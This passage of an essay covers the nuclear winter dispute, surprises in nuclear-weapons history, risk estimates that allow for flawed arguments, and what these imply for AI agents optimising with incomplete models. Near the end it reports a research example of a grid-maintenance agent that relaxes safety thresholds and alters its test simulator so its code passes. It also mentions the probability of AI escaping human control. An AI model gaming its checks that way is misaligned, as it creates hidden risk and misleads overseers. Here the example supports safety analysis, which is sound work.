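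The Academy suspected that its list was incomplete. According to the Office of Technology Assessment's summary of the 1975 study, a large war might do irreversible damage to the environment, but scientists understood the processes too poorly to say how, or to estimate the probability or size of the damage. They were like the farm manager who has never heard of seawater intrusion but suspects that heavy pumping might do unknown harm. Seven years later, Crutzen and Birks described a process that could do such damage.

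### The dispute about smaller wars

Interest in nuclear winter faded with the end of the Cold War, then revived when researchers asked whether a regional war could also change the climate. *Climatic consequences of regional nuclear conflicts* (Robock, Oman and colleagues, 2007) simulated a war in which 100 Hiroshima-sized bombs, together less than 0.03% of the explosive power of the world's arsenal, were used on subtropical cities. In the simulation, five million tonnes of soot lowered the average global temperature by about 1.25°C, and the planet was still about 0.5°C cooler ten years later. Mills and colleagues used the same amount of soot in a newer climate model and again found a long, severe cooling.

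A team at Los Alamos reached the opposite conclusion in *Climate impact of a regional nuclear weapons exchange* (Reisner, D'Angelo and colleagues, 2018). They kept the same scenario of a war between India and Pakistan with 50 bombs on each side, but simulated the fires as well as the climate. None of their simulations produced a nuclear winter. The effect on global temperature was much smaller than in earlier studies, stood out from normal variation only in the first five years, and was concentrated in the far north.

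| | Mills and colleagues | Reisner and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Soot from the fires | 5 million tonnes | About 3.7 million tonnes |
| Starting height of the soot | Placed between 9 and 13.5 km | Calculated, mostly below 9 km |
| Early loss to rain | 20%, assumed in advance | 78% of the soot below 9 km, within two months |
| Time for the soot that stays up to fall by 63% | 8.4 years | 4.2 years |

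The two teams disagree mainly because their soot started at different heights. Rain is more likely to remove soot that starts lower before sunlight can lift it. Both teams used the same climate model, and their soot amounts differed fairly little. When Reisner and colleagues put five million tonnes of soot at the height chosen in the earlier studies, they got a similar cooling. Hess notes that the 3.7 million tonnes in the Los Alamos simulation behaved much like one million tonnes in earlier studies.

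The height depends on the fire, and the fire depends on the fuel. Reisner and colleagues simulated a suburb of Atlanta, partly because they had data for it and partly because a weapons laboratory was reluctant to treat a foreign city as a target. The usual threshold for a firestorm is about 4 grams of fuel per square centimetre. In a 2019 reply, Robock and colleagues calculated that the suburb had only 0.14 grams in the 13 square kilometres around the explosion. A little arithmetic shows how low that is. If 100 fires of 13 square kilometres each leave five million tonnes of soot in the air, the soot per square centimetre of burned ground is

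$$\frac{5\times10^{12}\ \text{g}}{100 \times 1.3\times10^{11}\ \text{cm}^2} \approx 0.4\ \text{g}$$

That much soot would weigh almost three times as much as all the fuel in the centre of the simulated suburb, so the area could not have produced it however it burned.

Reisner and colleagues answered with two more simulations. Raising the fuel from 1 to 4 grams per square centimetre roughly doubled the soot, and raising it to 72 grams, well within the range that Toon's group had estimated for Indian and Pakistani cities, increased it only about sixfold. A bigger fire runs short of oxygen, so the soot doesn't increase in proportion to the fuel. They also said that their original method, which turned all the burned fuel into soot, had overestimated the soot by 10 to 100 times. They conceded that they had simulated a large merged fire, not a firestorm, but thought firestorms unlikely in cities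 built mainly of concrete, where the blast would leave smouldering rubble.

The two sides also disagree about the weather and how long the fire would burn. The Los Alamos simulation used dry, stable air. In moist air, water vapour condenses in the rising smoke and releases heat, which lifts the smoke further, but the resulting rain washes soot out. Nobody yet knows which effect would be stronger. The simulated fire lasted 40 minutes, whereas the wartime fires burned for hours. Reisner and colleagues think that paper and other light fuels would send up most of the soot early in the fire.

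Neither study settles the question. Mills and colleagues chose a height for the soot based on a simulation of the Hamburg fire and on a Canadian wildfire, then calculated what soot would do there. They did not show that it would reach that height. Reisner and colleagues calculated the height, but for a place with far less fuel than the cities in the scenario. Their extra simulations are a reasonable start on addressing the difference in fuel, but a convincing answer would need a realistic South Asian city, moist air and a fire that burns for hours.

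Ross thinks institutional interests have shaped the dispute. University and civilian government scientists have mostly predicted severe cooling, while scientists at the laboratories that design US nuclear weapons have mostly doubted it. The prospect of nuclear winter makes a first strike look suicidal, and Ross argues that the weapons laboratories benefit from a strategy that keeps a first strike possible. He doesn't regard the scientists who predict severe cooling as politically neutral either.

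But at least one weapons laboratory has also predicted substantial cooling. *Examining the Climate Effects of a Regional Nuclear Weapons Exchange* (2020), from Lawrence Livermore, simulated individual fire plumes and fed the soot into a climate model. According to ZME Science, simulated fires in dense cities cooled the planet by 1 to 1.5°C, while those in suburbs had little or no effect. This suggests that much of the gap between predictions comes from how densely built the modelled targets are.

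The Kuwaiti oil fires of 1991 give some evidence about how high smoke rises. That January, Carl Sagan and other proponents of the nuclear winter hypothesis warned that if Iraq set fire to Kuwait's oil wells, the smoke might rise high enough to damage harvests in South Asia. Iraqi forces set more than 600 wells alight. The smoke darkened and cooled the Gulf region, but very little of it reached the stratosphere, and the wider disaster didn't happen. Sagan later acknowledged the mistake. The fires were a poor model of a burning city because they were scattered and didn't merge into a firestorm, but sunlight didn't lift the smoke as far as the forecast had assumed.

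Wildfires have since shown that self-lofting happens. Smoke from fires in British Columbia rose into the stratosphere in 2017 and stayed there for months. According to *Unexpected land-surface warming following a low-to-moderate forcing hypothetical nuclear war* (Cheung, Kushner and colleagues, 2025), the Australian fires of 2019 put 900,000 tonnes of smoke into the stratosphere, but only 2.5% of it was soot. That is about 22,500 tonnes, less than a two-hundredth of the amount in the disputed scenario.

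### The 2025 review and later work

Congress asked the National Academies to review the whole subject, and their committee published its report in June 2025. It proposed four scenarios for future studies, with 2,000, 400, 150 and 1 warheads. The committee did no modelling of its own and didn't predict the outcome of any scenario. It examined the research on each step from the explosions to the effects on society, and found that uncertainty accumulates along the way. A simple formula for the soot that reaches the stratosphere illustrates the problem:

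$$M = A \times F \times b \times e \times s$$

Here $A$ is the area burned, $F$ the fuel per unit of area, $b$ the share of the fuel that burns, $e$ the soot from each unit of burned fuel, and $s$ the share of the soot that reaches the stratosphere. Suppose each estimate could be wrong by a factor of two. If the errors are independent, they partly cancel, and the result is typically wrong by a factor of about five. If all five estimates are too high by a factor of two, or all too low, the result is wrong by a factor of 32. Published estimates for a full-scale war are about this uncertain. Cheung and colleagues cite a 1990 range of 20 to 290 million tonnes of soot.

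The National Academies consider climate simulations relatively robust, but knowledge of fires, ecosystems and human behaviour much weaker. They recommend that research groups run their models on the same scenarios, compare the results, and stop assuming a single height for the smoke. Their review omits fallout, a well-known effect, because their assignment from Congress excluded it.

Climate models can still produce unexpected results. Cheung and colleagues put 12 to 24 million tonnes of soot into a Canadian model that nobody had used for this purpose before. Most of the results were familiar, with years of lower temperatures and less rain. With 12 million tonnes, however, the Earth's surface was about 0.36°C warmer than normal in the first northern summer, because the soot-heated air sent more heat down to the ground. The warming was brief, and over the sixth to fifteenth years the surface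 averaged 0.17°C cooler than normal with 12 million tonnes and 0.62°C cooler with 24 million. The warming may be an artefact of the model, which represents the stratosphere coarsely, and the team ran the 12-million-tonne case only three times.

A British team published a simulation in 2026 of a regional nuclear war on the border between Ukraine and Russia. The northern hemisphere cooled by about 1°C in the first year, according to the University of Exeter's *Nuclear War at Ukraine-Russia border could trigger years of global climate disruption* (2026). Average temperatures fell by about 5°C in Russia and 4°C in the United States, and the effects lasted around six years. About 40% of the radioactive material attached to the soot came down in the southern hemisphere. Climate simulations of this kind model what soot does once it is in the air, but they can't determine how much soot a burning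 city would send up, or how high.

The United Nations has begun its first study since 1988 of the effects of nuclear war. *Panel on the Effects of Nuclear War*, from the UN's disarmament office (UNODA), says the work of the 21 scientists includes radioactive effects as well as climate, farming and health. The panel first met in September 2025, and its report is due in 2027. *The Effects of a Nuclear War* (2026), from Pugwash, an organisation of scientists concerned with weapons, said the panel's work was still under way in November 2026.

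The panel will have little new evidence about fires. In *The Science of Nuclear Winter* (2026), the abstract of a lecture at Stanford, Brian Toon writes that no US federal agency has developed a research programme on the question. He adds that there are no measurements of smoke from burning buildings, which could show how much of the smoke is soot.

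## What do those surprises imply about effects that nobody has modelled?

The history of nuclear weapons suggests a general argument about effects that are still missing from everyone's models:

1. Experts repeatedly missed or badly underestimated large effects.
2. The causes of those mistakes are still present.
3. So some large effects probably remain unmodelled.
4. So a risk calculated from today's models is lower than the true risk.

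The history gives only modest support for this argument. The argument's conclusion holds mainly for calculations that put the risk of a disaster very close to zero, and it would hold for those even without the nuclear record.

### Did experts repeatedly miss large effects?

*Nuclear War from a Cosmic Perspective* (Tegmark, 2015) lists three "crucial details" that the builders of nuclear arsenals missed. They underestimated the harm from radiation, for which the US government has since paid victims over $2 billion. They took about four decades to discover nuclear winter. They also overlooked how easily a war could start by accident, though that risk comes from people and machines rather than from the weapons' physical effects.

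Experts left out the process that caused a large effect in only two cases, the high-altitude pulse and the smoke from burning cities. In the other cases, they included the process but underestimated how large its effect would be.

An expert can guard against underestimating an effect by giving a wide range. Working at Los Alamos, Reines (1947) estimated in *Radioactive Pollution of the Earth's Atmosphere* how much radioactivity many explosions would spread around the world, and warned that his result was probably accurate only to within a factor of 20. A range that wide allows for most mistakes about fallout, but nobody could have learned about the effects of smoke from a fallout estimate, however wide its range.

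### Are the causes still present?

Researchers still extrapolate from smaller events and have no measurements of the smoke from burning buildings. They also tend to study one effect at a time. The Arms Control and Disarmament Agency admitted in 1975 that it had done this. It didn't know whether fallout and extra ultraviolet light together would make people, animals and plants more prone to disease. It also couldn't rule out a surprise if dust in the stratosphere combined with ozone loss.

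Other causes of those surprises have weakened. Computers are far better, and scientists outside the weapons laboratories now study the climate effects openly. Specialists also learned from each surprise, and none today would leave out the high-altitude pulse.

Apparently nobody has found a wholly new effect of comparable size since Crutzen and Birks described the smoke in 1982. This is only weak evidence that the list is nearly complete, because most of the accidental discoveries came from tests in the atmosphere and in space, which a treaty banned in 1963. Some unmodelled effects probably remain, most plausibly in the way known effects combine, but the record doesn't show that any of them is large.

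### From a calculated risk to the true risk

A calculated risk can be too low even if nobody can name a missing effect. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, point out that a calculation gives the probability of a disaster only on the assumption that the argument behind it is sound. The full probability of harm adds up two cases, one in which the argument is sound and one in which it is flawed:

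$$P(\text{harm}) = P(\text{sound})\,P(\text{harm} \mid \text{sound}) + P(\text{flawed})\,P(\text{harm} \mid \text{flawed})$$

Suppose experts calculate a risk of one in a billion, there is a 1% chance that their argument is flawed, and the risk is one in a thousand if it is. Then

$$P(\text{harm}) = 0.99 \times 10^{-9} + 0.01 \times 10^{-3} \approx 10^{-5}$$

The total risk is about one in 100,000, ten thousand times the calculated figure, and almost all of it comes from the possibility of a flaw. If the experts refined their calculation until it gave one in a trillion, the total risk would hardly change. *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017) reports that the physicist Michelangelo Mangano once spoke of a chance below $10^{-40}$ that the Large Hadron Collider would cause a black-hole disaster. Even a figure that small makes no practical difference to the total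 risk.

The evidence for a figure like 1% is indirect. Ord and colleagues cite an estimate that journals would retract between 0.1% and 1% of papers if every paper got the scrutiny that papers in the top journals get, and many flawed papers don't deserve retraction. Hospital staff, who have every reason to be careful, get 1 to 2% of drug doses wrong. Longer arguments also have more steps that could be wrong. One safety analysis for the RHIC particle collider needed about 30 steps. If each step had a one in 10,000 chance of error, the whole argument would have about a 0.3% chance of failing, which is far higher than the risk the analysis calculated, less than two in a billion per year.

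The probability of disaster if the argument is flawed is much harder to estimate, and many flaws are harmless. RHIC's safety case relied partly on the fact that cosmic rays have caused similar collisions for billions of years without destroying the Earth. Five years after the collider started running, Tegmark and Nick Bostrom noticed that people would observe an intact Earth however dangerous such collisions were, because nobody would be left to observe the alternative. When they corrected for this flaw, they still put the risk below one in a trillion per year. Ord and colleagues admit that there is very little basis for choosing a value for the probability of disaster given a flawed argument. If the example used one in a million instead of one in a thousand, the total risk would be about one in 90 million, which is still eleven times the calculated risk.

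A flaw could also mean that the true risk is lower than the calculated one, so not every calculated risk is too low. Ord and colleagues accept this in general, but a risk of one in a billion has almost no room to fall. Allowing for flaws barely changes a calculated risk of 10%, and it lowers the estimate when the calculation makes disaster nearly certain.

The irrigation agent's calculated risk of ruining the soil is exactly zero, so its actual risk is the chance that the model fails at the new pumping rate, multiplied by the chance that such a failure ruins the soil. The new scheme stops being worthwhile at a risk of about 11%, which the agent would reach if it put each chance at one in three. A routine 1% allowance for error wouldn't change its decision. The formula only stops the agent from treating the risk as zero, and doesn't determine how long it should wait before acting when a small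 risk remains.

A second argument lowers the risk if it would fail for different reasons than the first. Two independent arguments, each with a 1% chance of being flawed, are both flawed only once in 10,000 cases. But it is hard to find independent arguments when the problem is something nobody has thought of. Before Bravo, the Mike test and the enlarged fallout pattern from Nevada both wrongly suggested that the inhabited atolls were safe.

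Some critics worry that this reasoning would prohibit everything, since nobody can prove that dropping a pencil won't destroy the world. Ord and colleagues reply that without a plausible mechanism, *not* dropping the pencil is just as likely to destroy the world, so the two risks cancel out. This seems right for pencils, but it doesn't work for the farm, because any hidden harm from the present pumping has had decades to appear, unlike any from the new scheme.

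### The calculation that a bomb would not ignite the atmosphere

The Manhattan Project's most famous safety calculation turned out to be correct. In the summer of 1942 Edward Teller realised that a nuclear explosion would be hotter than anything before it on Earth, and wondered whether it could start a fusion reaction that would spread through the air or the oceans. *Lessons from the Development of the Atomic Bomb* (Ord, 2022) describes how further calculations convinced Teller and his colleagues that it couldn't. Emil Konopinski, Cloyd Marvin and Teller set out the argument in a Los Alamos report, LA-602, but only in 1946, a year after the first test. The earlier calculations were probably similar.

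A reaction can spread only if the burning region gains energy faster than it loses it. In air, the gain would come mainly from nitrogen nuclei fusing with each other. Most of the loss comes from electrons, which give off radiation as they swerve past nuclei, and air is so transparent that this radiation escapes. The report's safety factor is the ratio of the two rates:

$$\text{safety factor} = \frac{\text{rate of energy loss}}{\text{rate of energy gain}}$$

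The reaction dies out if the ratio of energy lost to energy produced is above 1. Konopinski and his colleagues deliberately exaggerated the danger wherever they were unsure. For example, they assumed that nitrogen nuclei would fuse whenever they collided with enough energy, and that each fusion would release as much energy as any likely reaction could.

Even on these assumptions, losses were thousands of times greater than gains at lower temperatures. The safety factor fell as the air got hotter, to a minimum of about 1.6 at around 100 billion degrees. That margin is narrow, but a bomb would have to heat a ball of air about 57 metres in radius to that temperature, and the first bomb fell short of this by a factor of about 100 million. Radiation escaping from a ball that large would also take more energy from the electrons, adding to the losses. Later measurements suggest that nitrogen fuses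 at most half as readily as the report assumed. In 1979 two physicists at Lawrence Livermore concluded that no explosion could set off a spreading reaction in the Earth's air or oceans.

Konopinski and his colleagues gave no probability of disaster, but they mentioned a "distant" possibility that the air might burn in some more complicated way, and recommended further work because the argument was complex and had little experimental support. *A critical look at risk assessments for global catastrophes* (Kent, 2003) traces the often-quoted figure of three in a million to the writer Pearl Buck. She reported in 1959 that Arthur Compton, one of the project's leaders, would have stopped the test if the chance of catastrophe had been higher than that, and that the calculated chance was slightly lower. Kent couldn't see how any calculation had produced such a number, so he asked Hans Bethe, who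 replied through a colleague that Compton had made it up and that it was far too large. Bethe says in an interview in Scientific American's *Bethe, Teller, Trinity and the End of Earth* that Compton had never seen the calculations and was still worrying about the danger years later.

Ord doubts that the scientists managed the risk well, even though they got the right answer. They worked in secret without outside review, and they wanted the bomb to be safe to test. He compares their calculation with the wrong forecast of Bravo's yield, as he also does in *The Precipice*. Los Alamos had spent longer on the Bravo forecast and knew more about fusion by then, yet the yield was about three times the 5 megatons that Ord gives as the forecast. Ord thinks the chance of a major error in the ignition calculation should have been below 1%, and that Bravo makes it hard to believe that it was.

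The comparison between Bravo and LA-602 is weaker than it seems. Ord and the 2008 paper both attribute Bravo's unexpectedly high yield to lithium-7, but modern calculations at two laboratories contradict that explanation. Whatever the cause, the forecast that proved wrong was a best guess, whereas LA-602 was a worst case. Los Alamos also made a worst-case estimate of Bravo's yield, and the actual yield was within it.

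The fallout forecast for Bravo would have been a better example for Ord. The planners added generous safety margins, but the forecast still failed because it was based on a wrong picture of the cloud. Konopinski and his colleagues could use a general limit that the fallout planners lacked, because any spreading reaction has to gain more energy than it loses. That limit covered many possible mechanisms, including some that nobody had worked out in detail. A safety argument is more likely to hold despite an unmodelled effect if it depends on a general constraint like this than if it depends on a detailed forecast with wide margins.

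### Is the record biased?

People remember surprises and forget uneventful tests. The United States had carried out 43 tests before Bravo, and most of them don't interest people writing about unexpected effects. But counting every test would understate the chance of a surprise under new conditions, because most tests resembled earlier ones. The surprises came mainly from the few tests under new conditions, such as a very large explosion on a coral reef or one in near-space, and the predictions for several of those were badly wrong.

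Another selection effect works in the opposite direction. If a surprise had killed everyone, nobody would be here to record it, so the history of nuclear testing could look much the same whether or not the tests carried a real risk of ending the world. The case against atmospheric ignition therefore rests on the physics, not on the fact that people are still alive.

Experts have also feared effects that turned out to be small or non-existent:

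| Subject | Forecast or fear | What happened, or the later view | Error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bravo's yield | 5 to 8 megatons | 15 megatons | Too low |
| Bravo's fallout | Inhabited atolls safe | Three atolls evacuated | Too low |
| High-altitude pulse | Bethe's 1957 estimate | More than 1,000 times as strong | Too low |
| Radio disruption from Starfish | A strong effect | Appreciably weaker | Too high |
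| Weather after large tests | Widespread changes, perhaps a typhoon | Some extra high cloud | Too high |
| Smoke from Kuwait's oil wells | Damaged harvests in South Asia | Cooling around the Gulf | Too high |
| Fallout from a world war | The end of all life | Ruled out | Too high |

The Arms Control and Disarmament Agency also dismisses an early fear that fallout would cause monstrous mutations in every living thing. Confident reassurances proved wrong too. *Don't Worry* discusses an article from two years before the Manhattan Project that told readers not to worry about runaway chain reactions, although they soon had good reason to.

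In these cases, experts made both large underestimates and large overestimates of harm, and the direction of the error may depend on who is forecasting. Ord and colleagues expect advocates of an experiment to lean towards judging it safe and opponents to lean towards judging it dangerous. Bravo's planners and Carl Sagan's warning about Kuwait fit that pattern, but a few hand-picked examples can't establish it.

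Leaving an effect out of a model amounts to setting it to zero. If the model already predicts great harm, a missing effect may reduce it, as with the ocean heat that the first nuclear winter calculations left out. But when an optimiser chooses a plan because its model predicts no harm, a missing effect can only add harm.

The nuclear cases also can't supply a rate of surprises for the formula. They involve one technology, a few laboratories and many of the same people, so one bad assumption could cause several failures. Even if somebody counted six tests under new conditions, found surprises in four and treated the tests as independent, the 95% confidence interval for the underlying rate would run from about 22% to 96%. *Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023), which compares AI with the *Challenger* space shuttle disaster, argues that people often have to use rough and disputed probabilities because doing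 nothing is also a choice. That is a good reason to make an estimate, but it will be mostly judgement.

### How far does the comparison carry over to an AI agent?

Ord wrote his history partly for people developing AI, though he warns that the parallel is loose. AI isn't a weapon, there is no world war, and companies may do much of the work that governments did in the 1940s. Tegmark argues that people should aim to get nuclear weapons and strong AI right the first time, because they may not get a second chance. *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight* (2025) proposes the name "Compton constant" for the probability that powerful AI will escape human control. It calls the story about Compton apocryphal and gives his figure as three in 100,000, ten times the number in Kent's account.

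In these comparisons, AI is the bomb and its developers are the physicists. The irrigation agent is more like the physicists, because it has to predict the effects of its own actions. The formula therefore matters more for the agent than for general worries about AI. *Big Bang, Low Bar* points out that people who worry about AI in general already put the probability of disaster far above the tiny values where a hidden flaw makes most of the difference. But an agent checking a single plan may well calculate a risk near zero, and a flaw in its model could then account for almost all the real risk.

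An agent may also act far more often than physicists tested bombs. A one in 100,000 risk of disaster sounds acceptable for a single decision, but over 10,000 independent decisions with that risk, the chance of at least one disaster is about 10%. If thousands of copies of an agent share one world model, they also share its gaps, so asking another copy to check a plan adds little independent evidence.

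In other respects an agent could do better than the weapons scientists. It might know much more of the published research than any person does, which would help it anticipate effects that specialists have already described. It can also make many predictions about small, reversible actions and count how often those predictions fail, whereas the planners of Bravo had very few comparable explosions to learn from. Ord and colleagues recommend a similar check, using smaller and more common accidents to test the model behind a risk estimate. But small-scale results can mislead, as the Nevada pattern did. Even if the irrigation agent had predicted the effects of ordinary pumping well, it would have little evidence about pumping at a rate nobody has tried.

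## Why does stronger optimisation make omitted effects more harmful?

An optimiser can become stronger by comparing more plans or by pushing its objective further. The more plans it compares, the more likely the top plan is to score highly because of an error in the model. Pushing the objective further can use up things the model leaves out, if they compete for the same resources as the things it includes. A stronger optimiser will probably also have a better model, but that helps less than one might expect.

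### Why the best-looking plan is usually overrated

Suppose an agent's scores for its plans are right on average but contain random errors. The top-scoring plan has probably been overrated, so the agent should expect it to do worse than predicted. James Smith and Robert Winkler called this the optimiser's curse in a 2006 paper. Ben-Haim (2019) gives a short proof in *Lecture Notes on the Optimizer's Curse*. The top-scoring plan's score is at least as high as the score of the truly best plan, which on average equals the best plan's true value. The top-scoring plan's true value is at most the best plan's true value. On average, therefore, the top-scoring plan's score is at least as high as its true value.

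The overestimate is largest when all the plans are equally good. If $n$ such plans have independent, normally distributed errors with standard deviation $\sigma$, the winner's score is too high by an average of

$$\sigma\,m(n), \qquad m(n) = \int_{-\infty}^{\infty} x\,n\,F(x)^{n-1} f(x)\,dx$$

Here $f$ is the bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and $F(x)$ is the probability that a draw from it falls below $x$.

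| Plans compared | Average overestimate of the winner, in standard deviations |
|---|---|
| 2 | 0.56 |
| 3 | 0.85 |
| 10 | 1.54 |
| 100 | 2.51 |
| 1,000 | 3.24 |

Suppose the irrigation agent scores 1,000 pumping schemes that are all truly worth 3,000 units, and its estimates have errors with a standard deviation of 100. The highest-scoring scheme will appear to be worth about 3,320. Chance alone would then produce an advantage about as large as the 300 units predicted for the new scheme.

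The curse is weaker when some plans are truly better than others, because the agent is more likely to pick the best one. With three plans whose true values are −1, 0 and 1, the average overestimate is 0.54. Smith and Winkler's 2006 paper gave 0.22, but a reader found an error in the simulation. Their 2007 correction shows that the curse weakens much more slowly than they first reported as the differences between plans grow.

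Seawater harms only the schemes that pump hard, so leaving it out of the model raises their scores relative to the others. If the model instead overrated every scheme by the same amount, the ranking would stay the same, and a longer search couldn't exploit the mistake.

Search also favours the plans that the agent understands least. The blogger titotal explains in *The best cause will disappoint you* that an option with an uncertain estimate can overtake a better-understood one. Suppose an agent compares 100 equally good plans, and its estimation errors have a standard deviation of 0.2 for the 90 familiar plans and 1 for the 10 unfamiliar ones. An unfamiliar plan will have the highest estimate about 97% of the time.

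Smith and Winkler's remedy is to pull each score towards the value the agent expected before the analysis, and to pull harder when the score is less reliable. If the agent expected a value of $\mu$, give or take $\tau$, the adjusted score is

$$\mu + \frac{\tau^2}{\tau^2+\sigma^2}\,(\text{score} - \mu)$$

This removes the curse if the agent has the right probabilities, but Ben-Haim asks where those would come from. An agent that has never thought of seawater can only guess how large $\sigma$ should be from how unfamiliar the scheme is. The formula also assumes that errors are equally likely to be favourable or unfavourable, whereas leaving out a harm always makes a plan look better than it is.

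### How omitted features pay for the others

Optimisation can also do harm without random errors. *Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) models a world with $L$ features that a person values. Each feature has a minimum value. The person's utility increases with each feature, but limited resources prevent all of them from rising together. A robot's objective counts only $J$ of the features, where $J < L$, and the robot keeps improving its score as far as the resources allow.

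Their first theorem is that if the robot settles on a final state, every omitted feature is at its lowest possible value. If one were higher, the robot could lower it slightly and use the freed resources to raise a feature its objective includes, so the state wouldn't be final.

They illustrate this with a system that recommends online content. The person values advertising income, good engagement, variety and a healthy community, and utility is the sum of the four. The squares of the four values can't add up to more than 100. The robot's objective counts only income and engagement. The figures below use an invented starting point and a floor of zero:

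| Stage | Income and engagement, each | Variety and community health, each | Robot's score | Person's utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 2.0 | 6.8 | 4.0 | 17.6 |
| Partway | 5.0 | 5.0 | 10.0 | 20.0 |
| End | 7.1 | 0.0 | 14.1 | 14.1 |

The person benefits at first, so early results would make the objective look well chosen. After the midpoint, the robot's score keeps rising while the person's utility falls below its starting level.

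In this example the floor limits the loss, but the second theorem gives the conditions under which the loss has no limit. Roughly, any large enough change to the world, in any direction, must be either impossible or bad for the person. More precisely, the set of feasible states with utility of at least $u$ must be compact for every $u$. If this holds and at least one omitted feature can fall far enough, the robot will eventually push the person's utility below any given level. If the compactness condition fails, some incomplete objectives don't lead to this result.

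The theorem doesn't predict how quickly the harm arrives. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell describe two ways to avoid the harm. The first is for the robot to hold every omitted feature constant, so that any gain in its score is a real gain for the person, though they admit that it is hard to avoid affecting a large and unknown set of features. The second is for the person to keep replacing the objective with one that counts whatever matters most at the time. This works if the robot wastes nothing and changes the world slowly enough for the person to react. The person must also be able to observe the omitted features, and nobody on the farm can do this for the salt.

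Strictly, the theorem is about ignorance of values, because the features are missing from the objective, but a gap in the world model can do the same damage. The irrigation agent's objective depends on healthy soil, but its predicted harvest doesn't depend on salt, so it will choose more water however much salt comes with it, even if it doesn't represent salt at all. Unlike the robot, the agent would eventually see its score fall, but only after the salt had ruined the soil.

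In *Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment*, Cross, Cymbalista and colleagues (2026) study agents that pass an idealised form of training meant to match their goals to people's. They identify conditions under which such an agent still drives human value below a set level as its optimising power grows, and recommend limiting that power as well as training the agent.

### When a planner learns its model from data

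Engineers have usually written a planning program's model and its goal together, so the goal covered everything the model could change. *An AI Safety Threat from Learned Planning Models* (Klassen, McIlraith and Muise, 2022) argues that the goal no longer matches the model when the program learns the model from data. The person who sets the goal may not know what the model contains, or may never have thought carefully about the situation it describes.

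They list six ways this can lead to harmful side effects. In most, the person sets an incomplete goal, perhaps expecting the planner to fill in common sense. Two are closer to the irrigation agent's problem. In one, the model has no term for the side effect, so nobody can tell the planner to avoid it. In the other, the model has the term but wrongly shows the effect as impossible. Even an explicit instruction to avoid the effect may then fail, because every plan will already appear to comply.

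Their example comes from an earlier study in which a robot truck drives across a grid to a factory, leaking oil that blocks a beaver and a raccoon. A planner that tries to keep other agents' goals within reach cleans up a few squares of oil so that the animals can get past. It can do this only because the researchers wrote oil and its effects into the model by hand. If a learned model left out the oil, the same planner would not clean it up.

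Klassen and colleagues ran no experiment of their own, so they show how a learned model could hide a side effect, but not how often this happens. But they also point out that a general-purpose learned model may have terms for many things the person never thought to mention, which would let a planner try to change as few of them as possible. They recommend that developers teach models more of an action's effects than the task requires. This would help with oil, which plenty of data could reveal, but less with an effect that never occurs in the data.

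### Telling a catastrophe from a poor result

Theoretical work on AI often measures how far an agent falls short of the best possible result. This measure doesn't distinguish catastrophes from ordinary shortfalls, because almost every useful system falls short of the best. For example, leaving the farm's pumps off for a year and ruining its soil are both worse than optimal. Comparing the agent with the worst possible result doesn't work well either, since only a capable agent that wanted to do harm would bring that result about.

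Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026), in *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance*, use two other reference points. The baseline value $V^{\emptyset}$ is what people can expect if nobody deploys the agent. The orthogonal value $V^{\perp}$ is the expected value of a course of events that has nothing to do with what people want. Formally, this course of events is a random trajectory that is independent of human preferences and has the probability distribution with the shortest possible description. For a number $\eta$ between 0 and 1, an agent's expected value $V$ is $\eta$-catastrophic if

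$$V \le \eta\,V^{\perp} + (1-\eta)\,V^{\emptyset}$$

At $\eta = 0$, the world is no better than it would be without the agent, and at $\eta = 1$, the agent has destroyed everything that made the world better than an arbitrary one. A robot that knocks over a vase leaves the world worse than it would be without the robot, but only by a tiny fraction of the difference between those two outcomes.

Marklund and colleagues illustrate the idea with Minecraft, a game in which players build with blocks. Filling the world with random blocks would destroy a city that a player had spent years building. That would be a catastrophe, but still better than filling the world with structures the player hates. For a simple grid world, they calculate a baseline value of about 7.8 and an orthogonal value of 0.

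On the farm, the baseline is 3,000 units, because the present pumping would continue without the agent. Suppose the orthogonal value is 0, since a random arrangement of land and water would rarely grow a crop. The new scheme, which actually harvests 550 units, then has a degree of catastrophe of 0.82, compared with 0.03 for leaving the pumps off for a year.

The definition can miss rare disasters because $V$ is an average. If the seawater had an 11% chance of arriving, the new scheme's expected harvest would be about 3,000, so the scheme would count as no loss. The probabilities also come from the designer or another outside judge. If that person hasn't thought of seawater either, the new scheme will look like an improvement. The definition is therefore better for judging how bad a known harm is than for finding new ones.

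### Would a more capable agent have a better model?

An obvious reply is that an agent good enough to cause such harm would also be good enough to predict it. Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025), in *General agents contain world models*, prove a version of this. They consider an agent that can pursue any goal made of up to $n$ steps and succeeds at least $1-\delta$ times as often as the best possible agent. Anyone who can observe how it acts on different goals can recover a model of the world from its choices. If an action leads from one state to another with true probability $P$, the recovered estimate $\hat{P}$ satisfies

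$$|\hat{P} - P| \le \sqrt{\frac{2P(1-P)}{(n-1)(1-\delta)}}$$

The possible error shrinks as the agent becomes more reliable or handles longer goals. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (2026) extends the result to agents that see only part of their environment.

The result covers common events much better than rare ones. With $n = 101$ and $\delta = 0.1$, the agent's model must estimate the probability of a 50% event to within about 7.5 percentage points. It must estimate the probability of a 1% event to within about 1.5 points, so it could still treat that event as impossible. Richens and colleagues point out that capable agents may never need to learn unlikely transitions. They also assume that the agent can get from any state to any other, which rules out permanent damage like the farm's ruined soil.

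A better model reduces the optimiser's curse. Considering 1,000 plans instead of 10 roughly doubles the overestimate, so an agent that also halves its errors keeps it about the same. But the errors that matter are those for the plans the agent chooses, which are often unfamiliar. According to a 2026 introduction to the subject, a world model also covers only "selected properties relevant to its intended purpose", so improving it for one purpose needn't fill its other gaps.

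Even a perfect model of the world wouldn't correct an incomplete objective. An earlier paper by Marklund and colleagues, *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (2026), describes an agent that maintains the software of a power grid. Its objective depends on the number of outages and whether the code passes simulated tests. Most outages are protective shutdowns, so the agent relaxes the safety thresholds that trigger them, then alters the simulator so that the code still passes. The result is a serious risk of a blackout, which an agent acting at random would be very unlikely to create.

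One set of theorems shows that a safe objective for a sufficiently capable agent may need an impractical amount of information about what people want. The main theorem assumes that knowing the value of one outcome reveals nothing about the value of any other. Real preferences are much more regular, so the theorem probably overstates the difficulty. Another version gives similar outcomes the same value, but still assumes that the value of one group of outcomes reveals nothing about the value of another.

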